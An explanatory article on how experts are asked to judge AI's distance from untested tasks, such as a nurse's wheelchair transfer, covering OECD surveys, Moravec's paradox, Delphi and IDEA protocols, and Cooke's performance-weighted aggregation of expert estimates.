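# Using expert estimates to judge how far AI is from tasks on which it has not been tested

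## Why some tasks have no test results, and what experts are asked instead

Researchers usually find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by running it on a set of problems and scoring the results. These tests cover only part of what people do at work and at home. Where no usable result exists, governments, economists and AI developers often ask experts how close AI is to doing the task, and treat the answers as evidence about automation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, has made the most thorough attempt to use this method.

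Moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair is one such task. In one practical examination for nurses in the United States, the candidate transfers a stroke patient with right-side paralysis from bed to wheelchair and back. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman write in an OECD study that the candidate must know the equipment, identify the patient, explain the procedure, work safely and hygienically, and position the patient's body correctly. Robots have performed parts of the task in demonstrations, but there is no standard score that shows whether a robot could pass the examination.

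In *Overview*, the opening chapter of the same OECD volume, Staneva divides measures of AI into direct and indirect ones. Direct measures come from standardised tests of AI performance. These include benchmarks such as ImageNet, which tests image recognition; datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; and competitions such as RoboCup, in which robots play football. Indirect measures rely on second-hand evaluation, including expert surveys, reviews of published results, and validations such as the US Food and Drug Administration's assessment of AI medical devices.

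Validations fit poorly in that list, because an assessor may well run the system to validate it. A clearer distinction is between results that come from running a system on the task and assessments that rest on someone's judgement without a new run. Staneva adds that indirect measures ultimately depend on direct ones. This can be only loosely true for the wheelchair transfer, because an expert has no scores for that task and must extrapolate from what machines have done in lifting, gripping, seeing and talking.

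### Why the results are missing

An evidence gap is a task, or a level of performance, that has no usable direct measure. These gaps have several causes, and the cause affects how much we can infer about difficulty from a missing result.

Some tasks lack results because few researchers have tried to automate them, and these tasks may turn out to be easy or hard. *CART-MPC* (2025), which presents a method for coordinating assistive devices, describes transferring (moving a person from a bed to a wheelchair, for example) as "one of the less explored" activities of daily living in caregiving robotics. Quantitative reasoning had also received less research attention than language when the OECD asked experts in 2021 about questions from its adult numeracy test. Elliott reports in *Project goals, constraints and next steps* that many of these experts thought AI could answer any specific type of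 question on the test if someone developed a system for it, which suggests a lack of effort more than a lack of technique.

Other tasks have no tests because researchers think they are too hard for current systems and do not attempt them. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes this pattern in its five-level scales of AI capability. The middle levels often have benchmarks, while the higher levels include abilities that nobody has evaluated. Experts supplied the estimates for those abilities. The OECD also names social interaction and creativity as areas without formal assessments. It is less clear whether systems are far from human performance in those areas or whether performance is hard to score.

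Test results can also be missing for problems that AI has already solved. Elliott observes that once researchers have effectively solved a problem, they stop producing results that demonstrate the solution. The OECD gives information retrieval by Google Search as an example of a solved challenge. These gaps probably do little harm as long as assessors remember that AI may be able to do a task even if there is no recent score for it.

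Finally, a test may exist and still fail to answer the question. One reason is saturation, when systems score so high that a test no longer separates them or shows their limits. The scores then confirm that systems can do the items on the test, but not whether they can do harder ones. Tests can also be too narrow, which is a common complaint about tests of care robots. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) scores, among other things, how hard a robot presses on a person and how steady the force is, but only in one fixed nursing-bed scene with the same human and robot models throughout. The results are useful evidence about contact forces, but they cover only a small part of the nurse's examination. According to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), evaluation confined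 to laboratories often misses what matters in daily use, such as recovery after faults, the workload of carers and the dignity of residents. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) likewise calls for moving from isolated feasibility demonstrations to standards specific to care.

These causes overlap. Few researchers have worked on the wheelchair transfer, perhaps partly because it is hard to work on. In *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, Kalamova reports that the OECD's experts worried about safety whenever a robot handles a human body and considered the difficulty of getting good robots for experiments a significant barrier. An expert who finds no published results therefore cannot easily tell whether a task is neglected or difficult, and one who assumes a neglected task is out of reach will tend to underestimate what a well-funded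 team could do.

### Ways of stating the distance

Distance from automation has no natural unit. Assessors have stated it in at least five ways:

| Form of the estimate | Question to the expert | Unit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present feasibility | Can AI do the task now? | Yes or no |
| Confidence | How sure are you that AI can do it? | Per cent |
| Missing capability | Which abilities does the task need that AI lacks? | Levels on a scale |
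| Development effort | What would it take to build a system that does it? | Money and development time |
| Date | When will AI be able to do it? | Years |

Answers in these five forms need not agree, even when every expert has the same facts. The wheelchair transfer shows why.

Lifting a patient out of bed illustrates the question of present feasibility. In November 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), reported that AIREC, a care robot from Waseda University and partner institutions, had moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair in a laboratory with no human help. The mannequin weighed 15 kg, and the researchers had loosely fixed its wrists and knees to make it easier to control. The robot's shoulders are too weak to lift a person of more than about 50 kg. At a contest in a Beijing retirement community that summer, a two-armed prototype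 lifted a person from a simulated care bed and set them down on a chair. The newspaper 北京日报, in *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026), gives the prototype's maximum load as 90 kg.

Whether these demonstrations justify a "yes" depends on which task the expert has in mind. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying healthcare robots, describes a wheelchair transfer unusually precisely, although it evaluates no robot. The patient weighs between 40 and 120 kg and can signal consent, the wheelchair is within 1.5 m, and someone supervises throughout. AIREC's weight limit would allow only the lightest patients in that range, and the Beijing prototype's limit is 30 kg below the maximum. The nursing examination also includes one-sided paralysis, a conversation with the patient and the return to bed. An expert could therefore answer "yes" for lifting something shaped like a person and "no" for the examination.

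Confidence ratings let experts express doubt, but a percentage doesn't always show what they doubt. In July 2022 the OECD asked 12 experts, "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out the task?" The options ran from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") through 50% ("Maybe") to 100%. As Kalamova explains, this scale combines the expert's certainty with a rating of the technology, so 0% means the expert is nearly certain that AI will fail. The OECD also told experts to count techniques that had worked only in research settings, and to allow "reasonable advance preparation" for a new domain. An expert could therefore answer 75% for a task that no existing machine performs. On the nursing task, most of the experts thought AI was not ready for a large part of the work.

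Asking experts which capabilities AI lacks is more informative than asking whether it can do the whole task, but the answers go out of date quickly. In September 2022, the OECD asked experts to compare AI's current level in each capability with the level that each task required. For the nursing task, they emphasised the complexity of language, the nuance of the movements and the depth of sensory perception. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards, and Kalamova notes that it appeared to close some of the gaps in language and reasoning. 凤凰网 lists different limits for the AIREC robot in 2026. It lacks shoulder strength, and it plays back movements learned in simulation without correcting them as it goes. The list of missing capabilities can therefore change considerably while the answer for the whole examination task remains "no".

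Estimates of development effort depend heavily on how much of the task the engineer may redesign. *CART-MPC* mentions hybrid devices that serve as both bed and wheelchair, which reduces the need for transfers. If a hospital accepted such a device, the engineering project might be modest, whereas a general-purpose robot that lifts any patient in any bedroom would presumably take far more work. Some of the OECD's experts raised this ambiguity, asking whether the survey was about a humanoid robot or specialised equipment for assisting patients.

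Experts have been asked for dates longer than for any other kind of estimate. The Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the earlier results, was originally used to judge when a technology would become reality (Cuhls, 2016). Japan has run national surveys of this type since 1971 (Yokoo and Koshiba, *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*). A predicted date is only as clear as the event it refers to. RIBA-II, an earlier Japanese robot, lifted a patient in a demonstration in 2011 and entered Guinness World Records as the first prototype able to lift a patient from a bed or wheelchair. Fifteen years later, AIREC's transfer of a mannequin drew public attention as another first. Someone who had predicted in 2005 that robots would "move patients" by 2011 could claim to be right, and so could a sceptic who had said that no robot would do a nurse's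 transfer before 2026.

### Feasibility, adoption and jobs

All five forms concern technical feasibility, not whether a hospital or care home would adopt a feasible system. Experts in the OECD study pointed out that a specialised machine might do a task efficiently but still cost too much compared with human labour. *CART-MPC* attributes the absence of earlier transfer robots from real caregiving to safety considerations and their size. Regulation also matters, and *CRAB-H* notes that a transfer robot in Europe would probably fall under the rules for medical devices. Adoption can also begin before a technology is complete. Care homes in several parts of China are already piloting transfer devices, according to 凤凰网.

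Automating a task does not necessarily eliminate jobs. Carers in Japan lift patients about 40 times a day on average, and some estimates put the country's shortage of care workers at roughly 590,000 by 2040. With such a shortage, a robot that did all of this lifting could spare carers a great deal of physical strain without replacing any of them.

Economists use the term exposure for the degree to which AI could in principle do or speed up the tasks of an occupation. *Workers’ exposure to AI*, a research brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), cautions that exposure measures show what machines could technically automate, not whether automation would be profitable or how it would affect employment. The OECD's 2026 exposure measure compares the capabilities of current AI with the requirements of occupations, and the OECD similarly cautions that actual effects will depend on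 adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice. If one expert allows for cost or public resistance when rating feasibility without saying so, and another does not, they are answering different questions, and their ratings alone will not reveal this.

### Who counts as an expert

The experts asked are usually AI researchers, but their knowledge varies considerably. Of the 12 experts who rated the OECD's occupational tasks, four specialised in robotics and eight mainly in AI without a body. The roboticists were more confident on average, although Kalamova warns against concluding much from so small a group. Both groups doubted that AI could handle the physical side of nursing. Some experts did not know the occupations well and searched the internet for explanations of nursing and cosmetic procedures. One suggestion from the panel was to pair an AI expert with a specialist in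 the work.

People who do a job know where it goes wrong. The ILO (2025) surveyed 1,640 employed people about the potential for automating 2,861 tasks, collecting 52,558 data points, and compared their views with those of a smaller group of international experts. Workers have the opposite weakness to AI researchers. A nurse may know exactly how a patient transfer fails but have little idea what robots can do in a laboratory. Forecasters may lack both kinds of knowledge. Their claim to expertise is that they have practised assigning probabilities to future events and have a record that others can check.

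### The OECD project

The OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation launched its AI and the Future of Skills project in 2019, following a 2016 pilot in which experts judged whether AI could answer questions from the OECD's test of adult skills. According to Révai, Staneva and Baret, the project's two guiding questions are which human capabilities will remain too difficult for AI and robotics over the next few decades, and what education and training most people will need to develop some of them. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Andreas Schleicher describes the project as the first steps towards a "PISA for AI", a reference to the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds.

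The project team reviewed existing classifications and tests of skills in 2019–20. In 2021–22 it tried out expert ratings of education tests and occupational tasks, and ways of using direct measures. It began combining these approaches in 2023–24. On 3 June 2025 the OECD released a trial version of nine AI capability indicators, whose ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. The exposure measure followed in May 2026. In its 2025 plans the OECD also proposed a monthly expert survey, to start in 2026, on aspects of AI that public benchmarks do not assess. Initial work on new tests for the missing levels of capability was planned for 2027.

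## The argument for relying on experts where nothing has been tested

The OECD's plan to survey experts on what benchmarks miss goes back to an argument Elliott made in 2023. The project team had originally meant to rely only on experts, who would rate AI on questions from human tests. Benchmark results would matter only so far as the experts happened to know them. The plan proved hard to sustain. The experts objected that human tests bring out differences between people, which may not be the differences that matter for AI. There were also too few suitable experts, probably several hundred worldwide by Elliott's estimate, and each took several hours to rate a single test. Meanwhile, AI researchers had produced potentially thousands of benchmarks and other tests. The team therefore had to work out where it still needed experts and where it could use test results.

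### Three phases

In Elliott's answer, the main source of information about a level of performance changes over time. At first the level is too hard for any system to attempt, so there are no results to report and expert judgement is the only source. Later, researchers begin to work on the problem and create benchmarks to track their progress, and these become the main source. Once systems have effectively solved the problem, researchers move on, and assessors have to rely on judgement again.

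Assessors still need experts when they use benchmarks. Someone has to choose among the benchmarks, identify which kinds of performance they leave out, and work out what they show together about a broader ability such as reading. This takes a lot of work because benchmarks follow no common classification and most lack a comparison with humans.

If the argument is right, experts should agree easily about tasks far above or far below the state of the art. They should disagree about tasks near it, because the right answer there depends on recent results that some of them have not seen. Researchers could test this by asking a panel to rate many tasks and checking whether the ratings vary most for tasks near the state of the art.

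A percentage scale would produce part of this pattern by itself. If the average confidence for a task is 5%, at most one expert in 20 can have answered 100%. An average of 50% could mean that every expert answered 50%, or that half answered 0% and half answered 100%. A fair test would need another way to judge how far AI is from each task, such as results from systems that attempted the tasks later. The roboticists and AI researchers who rated the nurse's wheelchair transfer did agree in doubting that AI could handle the physical side, but a single task cannot show where experts start to disagree.

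### Deciding what is "clearly beyond" AI

The argument is partly circular. Elliott expects expert judgement to work well for tasks that are clearly too hard for current systems. But if nobody has tested a system on a task, the claim that it is clearly too hard is itself an expert judgement.

The same problem affects the OECD's capability scales. Elliott planned to include levels "clearly beyond current AI techniques" and to illustrate each with tasks that experts ranked consistently by difficulty. Dropping the tasks on which experts disagree makes the scale clearer, but it also removes the cases most likely to show that experts do not know where the limit of current AI lies. Agreement on the remaining tasks is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

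When experts with different knowledge agree, that is some evidence that they are right. But if they have all read the same papers and seen the same demonstrations, ten matching ratings may provide little more evidence than one.

Mathematics offers an unusually good check on such judgements, because a computer can verify a proof. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from 652 open problems as the most interesting and apparently difficult. Bloom calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a $300 budget per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved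 none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more.

Bloom's judgement held up for the other 63, at least against the models of August 2026. Some of the models' failures may have come from having to write the argument in Lean, a formal proof language, rather than from the mathematics. The successes are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on such lists. GPT-6 Astra settled one of the conjectures, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six of its attempts, and the cheapest attempt took five hours and cost $47. Bloom's selection did not indicate that this conjecture would be easy for the model. Bloom was judging difficulty for mathematicians, not for AI, but experts who rate an untested task often have little evidence beyond how hard it is for people.

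### Neglect and difficulty

For neglected tasks there is a further problem, because the absence of a success says little about difficulty unless someone has tried.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 50 of 100 tasks are hard, meaning that current techniques would fail at them, and that a serious attempt at an easy task succeeds 90% of the time. If researchers attempt all 100 tasks, they leave the 50 hard ones and, on average, 5 easy ones unsolved. The probability that an unsolved task is hard is then 50/55, or 0.91. If they attempt only one task in ten, they solve 4.5 easy ones on average and leave 45.5 unsolved. The probability that an unsolved task is hard is then 50/95.5, or 0.52, barely more than the initial 0.50.

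In general, if *h* is the share of hard tasks, *a* the share of tasks that researchers attempt and *s* the success rate on easy ones, then

P(hard | unsolved) = *h* / [*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *as*)].

The 0.52 is an average over tasks with different histories. An expert who knows that a capable team tried a task and failed can return to 0.91. For a task nobody has tried, the figure is 0.50. Knowledge of failed attempts, many of which researchers never publish, is therefore one of the most useful things an expert can contribute.

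The example also assumes, unrealistically, that researchers choose tasks without regard to difficulty. If they instead attempt half of the easy tasks and a tenth of the hard ones, an unsolved task is hard with probability 0.65, because the lack of an attempt is then mild evidence of difficulty. This inference holds only if researchers can tell in advance which tasks are easy, which is the ability in question.

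Bloom's website has real examples of problems that looked difficult but had merely been neglected. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on the 700 problems then listed there as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, of which 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions appeared to be new, though the team's experts thought none of them would make a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". That conclusion applies to the 13 problems and should not be extended to the hundreds on which the agent made no progress.

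Early AI successes on much easier problems led some people to assume, wrongly, that all of Erdős's problems were trivialities nobody had bothered to solve, as Bloom recounts in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). On 16 April 2026 Bloom responded with a list of ten problems that were not trivial. One was the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős first posed it in 1946 and offered $500 for an answer. An OpenAI system disproved the conjecture a month after Bloom's list.

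Bloom was right that this was not just an easy problem that people had overlooked, but had not expected AI to solve it so soon. Bloom also thinks mathematicians probably spent most of their effort trying to prove the conjecture and little trying to disprove it. Even a famous problem can therefore be neglected in one direction, which makes "attempted" a less clear-cut category than the illustration suggests.

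### Moravec's paradox

How hard a task is for people is a poor substitute for test results or a history of attempts when judging how far AI is from doing it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox.

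Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so we do them well without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we are not very good at it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that for evolution to refine a skill, the skill must be old and must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Erdil also points out that the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes of information, far too little to specify the brain's connections, so evolution could refine only the brain's design and its way of learning.

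Erdil also explains why our intuitions mislead us. We tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people surpass the typical person. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, so that looks easy, whereas mathematics looks hard because mathematicians differ enormously in what they achieve. But if evolution has already brought everyone close to the same high standard, a small spread between people may be a sign that machines will struggle. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies this idea to the US labour market, using variance in human performance as a proxy for evolutionary refinement. Erdil treats this variance as one signal among many.

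Another, more practical explanation is that a programmer can write down the rules of checkers but not how to hold a knife. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, notes that describing a physical skill to a machine works about as badly as describing violin playing to a beginner.

Arvind Narayanan questions whether there is a paradox to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested the claim. A test would need a sample of all tasks, rated for difficulty both for people and for AI. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or apparently hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so what is hard for people and what is hard for AI are bound to look opposed. This is a serious objection, and the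 same selection of tasks creates evidence gaps.

In 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons, and the mathematical results of 2026 fit that order. They also fit Narayanan's suggestion that AI does well wherever it can get fast and accurate feedback, since a computer can check a proof. A task like senior management would distinguish the two views better. Erdil expects AI to take over substantial parts of it relatively early, because humans are bad at it and vary widely in ability, while Narayanan doubts that AI will soon be superhuman at running a company.

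Robots do not fit Moravec's paradox neatly either. Mobility was one of his two examples of what machines could not do, yet Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that robots that navigate on their own already deliver food in several cities and carry goods in warehouses. Most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects were still in the laboratory. Walking robots are further behind than wheeled ones. For *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026), Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' leading humanoids could reliably handle any set of stairs or any doorway, and neither would say that they could.

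Folding laundry is another standard example of a chore that is easy for people but hard for robots. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a purpose-built machine from the French company Gobano Robotics folded towels through an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, with a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a human worker's throughput. It handled only white towels, so an expert asked whether AI can "fold laundry" would still need to know what kind of laundry is meant.

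The same pattern appears outside physical tasks. *CogToM* (2026) tests language models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or perceive. It uses agreement between two human experts as a measure of how easy each type of question is for people. For most types, models did well where the humans agreed and worse where they did not. But on some types where the humans agreed more than 90% of the time, average model accuracy was between 30% and 80%. Human difficulty was therefore a reasonable guide to model performance on most types of question but a bad one on a minority, and an assessor with no test results could not have known which types those were.

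### Reasoning from component capabilities

The best defence of Elliott's position is that experts know which technologies a system would need for a task and can consider which of those work, so they need not guess when there are no test results or go by how hard the task feels. The OECD's experts reasoned this way when they explained their ratings of occupational tasks, often naming capabilities that a task required and AI lacked. Most of their discussion concerned abilities that people acquire without much schooling, such as noticing what is going on in a workplace or handling objects, so they do not seem to have assumed that what is easy for people is easy for AI.

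In one worked example, Rivière and Denain asked whether a robot could connect the cables inside a desktop computer. No robot had attempted the whole job, but robots had plugged cables into a computer's accessible ports. One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. The Chinese battery maker CATL had humanoid robots attaching connectors on flexible cables with 99% reliability and at human speed. Nobody had shown a robot doing the same work in a cramped case, where it has to fit its hand in and can see very little. Rivière and Denain therefore rated the task as having "significant limits in lab".

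An estimate like this is much less circular than just saying that the task is too hard. Other experts can check each component, and a single new demonstration inside a computer case would show which part of the reasoning to revise.

It is harder to judge whether the components will work together. Elliott notes that rating a work task requires judging each capability and how they all combine, and suggests that such tasks may be a poor way to gather judgements about the current level of AI. Robot hands show the difficulty. Newman (2026) reports in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that the human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and some robot hands have 27. Some robotic fingertips have thousands of touch sensors. Yet no robot hand matches the human one in flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability at once. An expert who assessed these features separately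 would overestimate how close robot hands are to human ones.

Small failure rates also compound over many steps. If a robot performs each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes the whole sequence only about 60% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do far better, and Gobano describes this kind of recovery as a core part of its towel-folding system. To estimate how reliably a system would perform an untested task, an expert therefore has to know how it behaves after an error, which demonstration videos seldom show.

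A component that works in one place may also fail in another. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door with a key, but it oriented the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that the company had trained it on that lock. They advise assuming that a skill does not transfer to new objects or settings unless someone has shown that it does.

Reasoning from today's components is riskier for predicting how long a task will remain out of reach than for judging what AI can do now, because future systems may not use those components. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation from current systems works better for tasks that AI can already do to some degree than for tasks it cannot do at all. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers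 could spell out as rules. Advances in deep learning, in which systems learn from examples, proved this wrong within a decade. Computer vision had already improved sharply when the paper appeared. Narayanan points out that most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement existed before Moravec's book was published, so an expert in 1988 could have known the components and still missed what they would make possible.

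For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. Erdil estimates that developers can already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from, so what they lack is better algorithms. This is a reason to doubt any expert who says that a task is permanently out of reach. It helps much less in predicting whether a robot will wire a computer in two years or in twenty, because nobody knows how long it will take to find the missing algorithms.

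## How experts are questioned and their answers combined

An expert who reasons carefully from components may still miss a demonstration that a colleague knows about, so assessors usually question several people and combine their answers. Structured procedures for doing this are called expert elicitation. In behavioural aggregation, the experts discuss a question until they reach a common answer. In mathematical aggregation, they answer separately and an analyst calculates a combined figure. Many procedures mix the two, as Baret, Révai and colleagues explain in their account of the OECD's own trials.

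### Surveys, Delphi and group discussion

The simplest procedure is a one-shot survey. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, and the analyst usually averages the answers. A survey can reach many people, but an expert who misunderstands a question has no chance to notice.

Delphi studies add feedback by showing the experts a summary of the group's answers before each new round. The rounds continue until the experts agree or their answers stop changing. The answers are anonymous, so a forceful participant has less influence. In the classical form, however, the experts never meet, which is a drawback if only one of them has seen the AI system being judged.

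*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a Delphi variant that includes a discussion. Each expert studies the background material, then privately writes down estimates and the reasons for them. The facilitator collates these and leads a discussion of the main disagreements. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the group or change their mind, and the analyst combines the results.

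For each quantity, the experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence in the range. If asked how many of 100 wheelchair transfers the best current robot would complete, an expert might answer at least 5, at most 60, and probably 20, with 80% confidence that the truth lies in that range. Asking this way is meant to reduce overconfidence.

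In facilitated consensus methods, such as the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first make private judgements, then discuss them and try to settle on a single probability distribution for the group. Discussion can help by leading people to defer to whoever knows most about each part of the question, but it can also make the group more extreme or more confident than its evidence justifies.

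There is little evidence about which procedure works best. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, know of no well-powered experiment that compares the established protocols. They report that discussion usually improves a group's judgement, although experts tend to stick to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them. Simulations and experiments suggest that 5 to 12 experts are enough for a fairly stable average. Credentials and peer recommendations don't predict who will judge uncertain facts well, so Hanea, Hemming and Nane advise recruiting people with varied backgrounds.

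### Cooke's classical model

If credentials are a poor guide to good judgement, an analyst can test the experts instead. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, experts answer seed questions alongside the target questions. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions or will learn them soon, but the experts do not. The analyst then gives more weight to the target answers of experts who did well on the seed questions.

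For every question, an expert gives three percentiles, which are the values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the analyst turns these into two scores.

The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall where they should. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If *s* gives the shares of the *M* true answers that actually landed in each interval, the analyst calculates

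2*M* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ),

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right. With ten seeds, the best achievable score is 0.83, for an expert with one true answer in each outer interval and four in each inner one. An expert whose ranges missed the truth six times in ten, three times on each side, would score about 0.002.

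The information score measures how much the expert's distribution differs from a flat one, in which every value is equally likely. If the quantity being estimated is a percentage, an expert who gives 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2, while one who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

Expert *i*'s weight is then

*w*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ*I*ᵢ**1**[*C*ᵢ ≥ *α*] / Σⱼ *C*ⱼ*I*ⱼ**1**[*C*ⱼ ≥ *α*],

where *C* is the calibration score, *I* the average information score and *α* a cut-off. The term in bold equals 1 if the expert's calibration reaches the cut-off and 0 if it does not.

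Calibration dominates this formula. If a cautious expert scores 0.83 for calibration and 0.55 for information, and an overconfident one scores 0.002 and 1.2, the cautious expert gets more than 99% of the weight without a cut-off and all of it with a calibration cut-off of 0.05. Of 322 experts in studies from before 2006, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

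### Seed questions for untested tasks

Checking experts against known answers is hard in any field, because people turn to experts when other data do not exist, as *Expert Elicitation* points out. With AI capabilities, an evidence gap by definition has no known answer, so the seed questions used to check experts must come from tasks that someone has tested or is about to test.

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions from the same field as the target questions, with answers that will appear shortly after the elicitation. Their last resort is questions from a neighbouring field whose answers already exist. AI research can readily supply the preferred kind, because new benchmark scores and competition results appear all the time. Scores that are already published make worse seeds, because an expert who has read the paper can recall the number instead of estimating it.

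Even good seed questions may test the wrong knowledge. Suppose an analyst asks a panel to predict how steadily a simulated robot will press on a patient in a nursing bed. A roboticist who predicts this well has shown some knowledge of contact forces. The classical model would also give extra weight to that roboticist's opinion on whether a robot could explain a transfer to a stroke patient, though the seed question does little to justify this.

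Tested tasks differ systematically from untested ones, so an expert who is well calibrated on benchmarks could be badly calibrated on untested tasks. Hanea and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to adjacent fields.

The standard classical model needs quantities on a continuous scale, but "Can AI do this task?" has a yes-or-no answer. A version for such questions exists, but it needs many more seed questions and has rarely been used. An analyst could instead ask how many of 100 attempts would succeed, provided that the seed questions take the same form. Hanea and Nane insist on this because experts who are good at one kind of uncertain judgement may not be good at another. They also recommend at least 15 seed questions for an elicitation of up to 35 target questions, which would add considerably to the work of experts who already spend hours rating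 a single test.

### The dispute over performance weights

Gene Rowe and Fergus Bolger, who helped write the OECD's chapter on elicitation, also criticize performance weights. The chapter cites their work for the objections that valid weights are difficult to obtain and that unequal weighting may alienate the experts. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that their evaluation of the classical model had not used extensive public data on how experts perform.

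Those data have since grown. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. They calculated weights from about 80% of the seed questions in each study and checked the combined distributions against the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 studies. Randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel did not reproduce the differences in performance between the real experts, so some people seem to be consistently better at making such estimates.

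The comparison somewhat favours the classical model, because it measures success by calibration multiplied by information, the same product that determines the model's weights. Performance weighting scored higher overall because it produced narrower distributions. Its average calibration score was slightly lower than that of equal weighting (0.43 against 0.54), though a perfectly calibrated assessor would average only 0.5. Its advantage was largest in studies where a single expert received all the weight, so it depends partly on having an outstanding expert on the panel.

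The results for single best estimates are more useful to someone without good seed questions. The usual shortcut is to average the experts' medians. Its errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted ones. The ratio of these figures suggests that performance weights reduced the typical error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for their uncertainty and pooling whole distributions.

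One of the studies asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of the equally weighted pool was close to 200.

The critics' doubts about whether the weights are valid therefore seem stronger for untested AI tasks than for fields with good seed questions. But asking experts for ranges and pooling them helps even without seed questions.

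### Mean, median, majority and odds

Most assessments of AI have used simpler ratings than full distributions. Suppose five experts state their confidence that AI can do a task as 0%, 25%, 25%, 75% and 100%. The same five ratings support quite different conclusions:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 45% |
| Median | 25% |
| Simple majority | No, because three of the five are below 50% |
| Two-thirds majority | No verdict, because three of five is only 60% |
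| Pooled odds, with 0% and 100% changed to 1% and 99% | 45% |
| Pooled odds, with 0% and 100% changed to 0.1% and 99% | 34% |

The mean uses every rating, so one extreme answer can move it a long way. If the expert who said 100% had said 50%, the mean would have fallen to 35%, but the median would have stayed at 25%. A majority rule discards even more detail than the median, since it treats 49% and 0% as the same vote.

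To pool odds, an analyst converts each probability into odds, so that 25% becomes 1 to 3, and takes the geometric mean. This gives near-certain answers more influence than averaging the probabilities does. If two experts say 1% and 50%, the average is 25.5%, but the pooled odds correspond to about 9%. The method fails for answers of exactly 0% or 100%, where the odds are zero or infinite. The analyst has to replace these answers with something less extreme, and a seemingly trivial choice of replacement can change the result. If the first expert had said 0%, replacing it with 1% would give a pooled probability of about 9%, while replacing it with 0.1% would give about 3%. Anyone who plans to pool odds should therefore not offer experts 0% and 100% as options.

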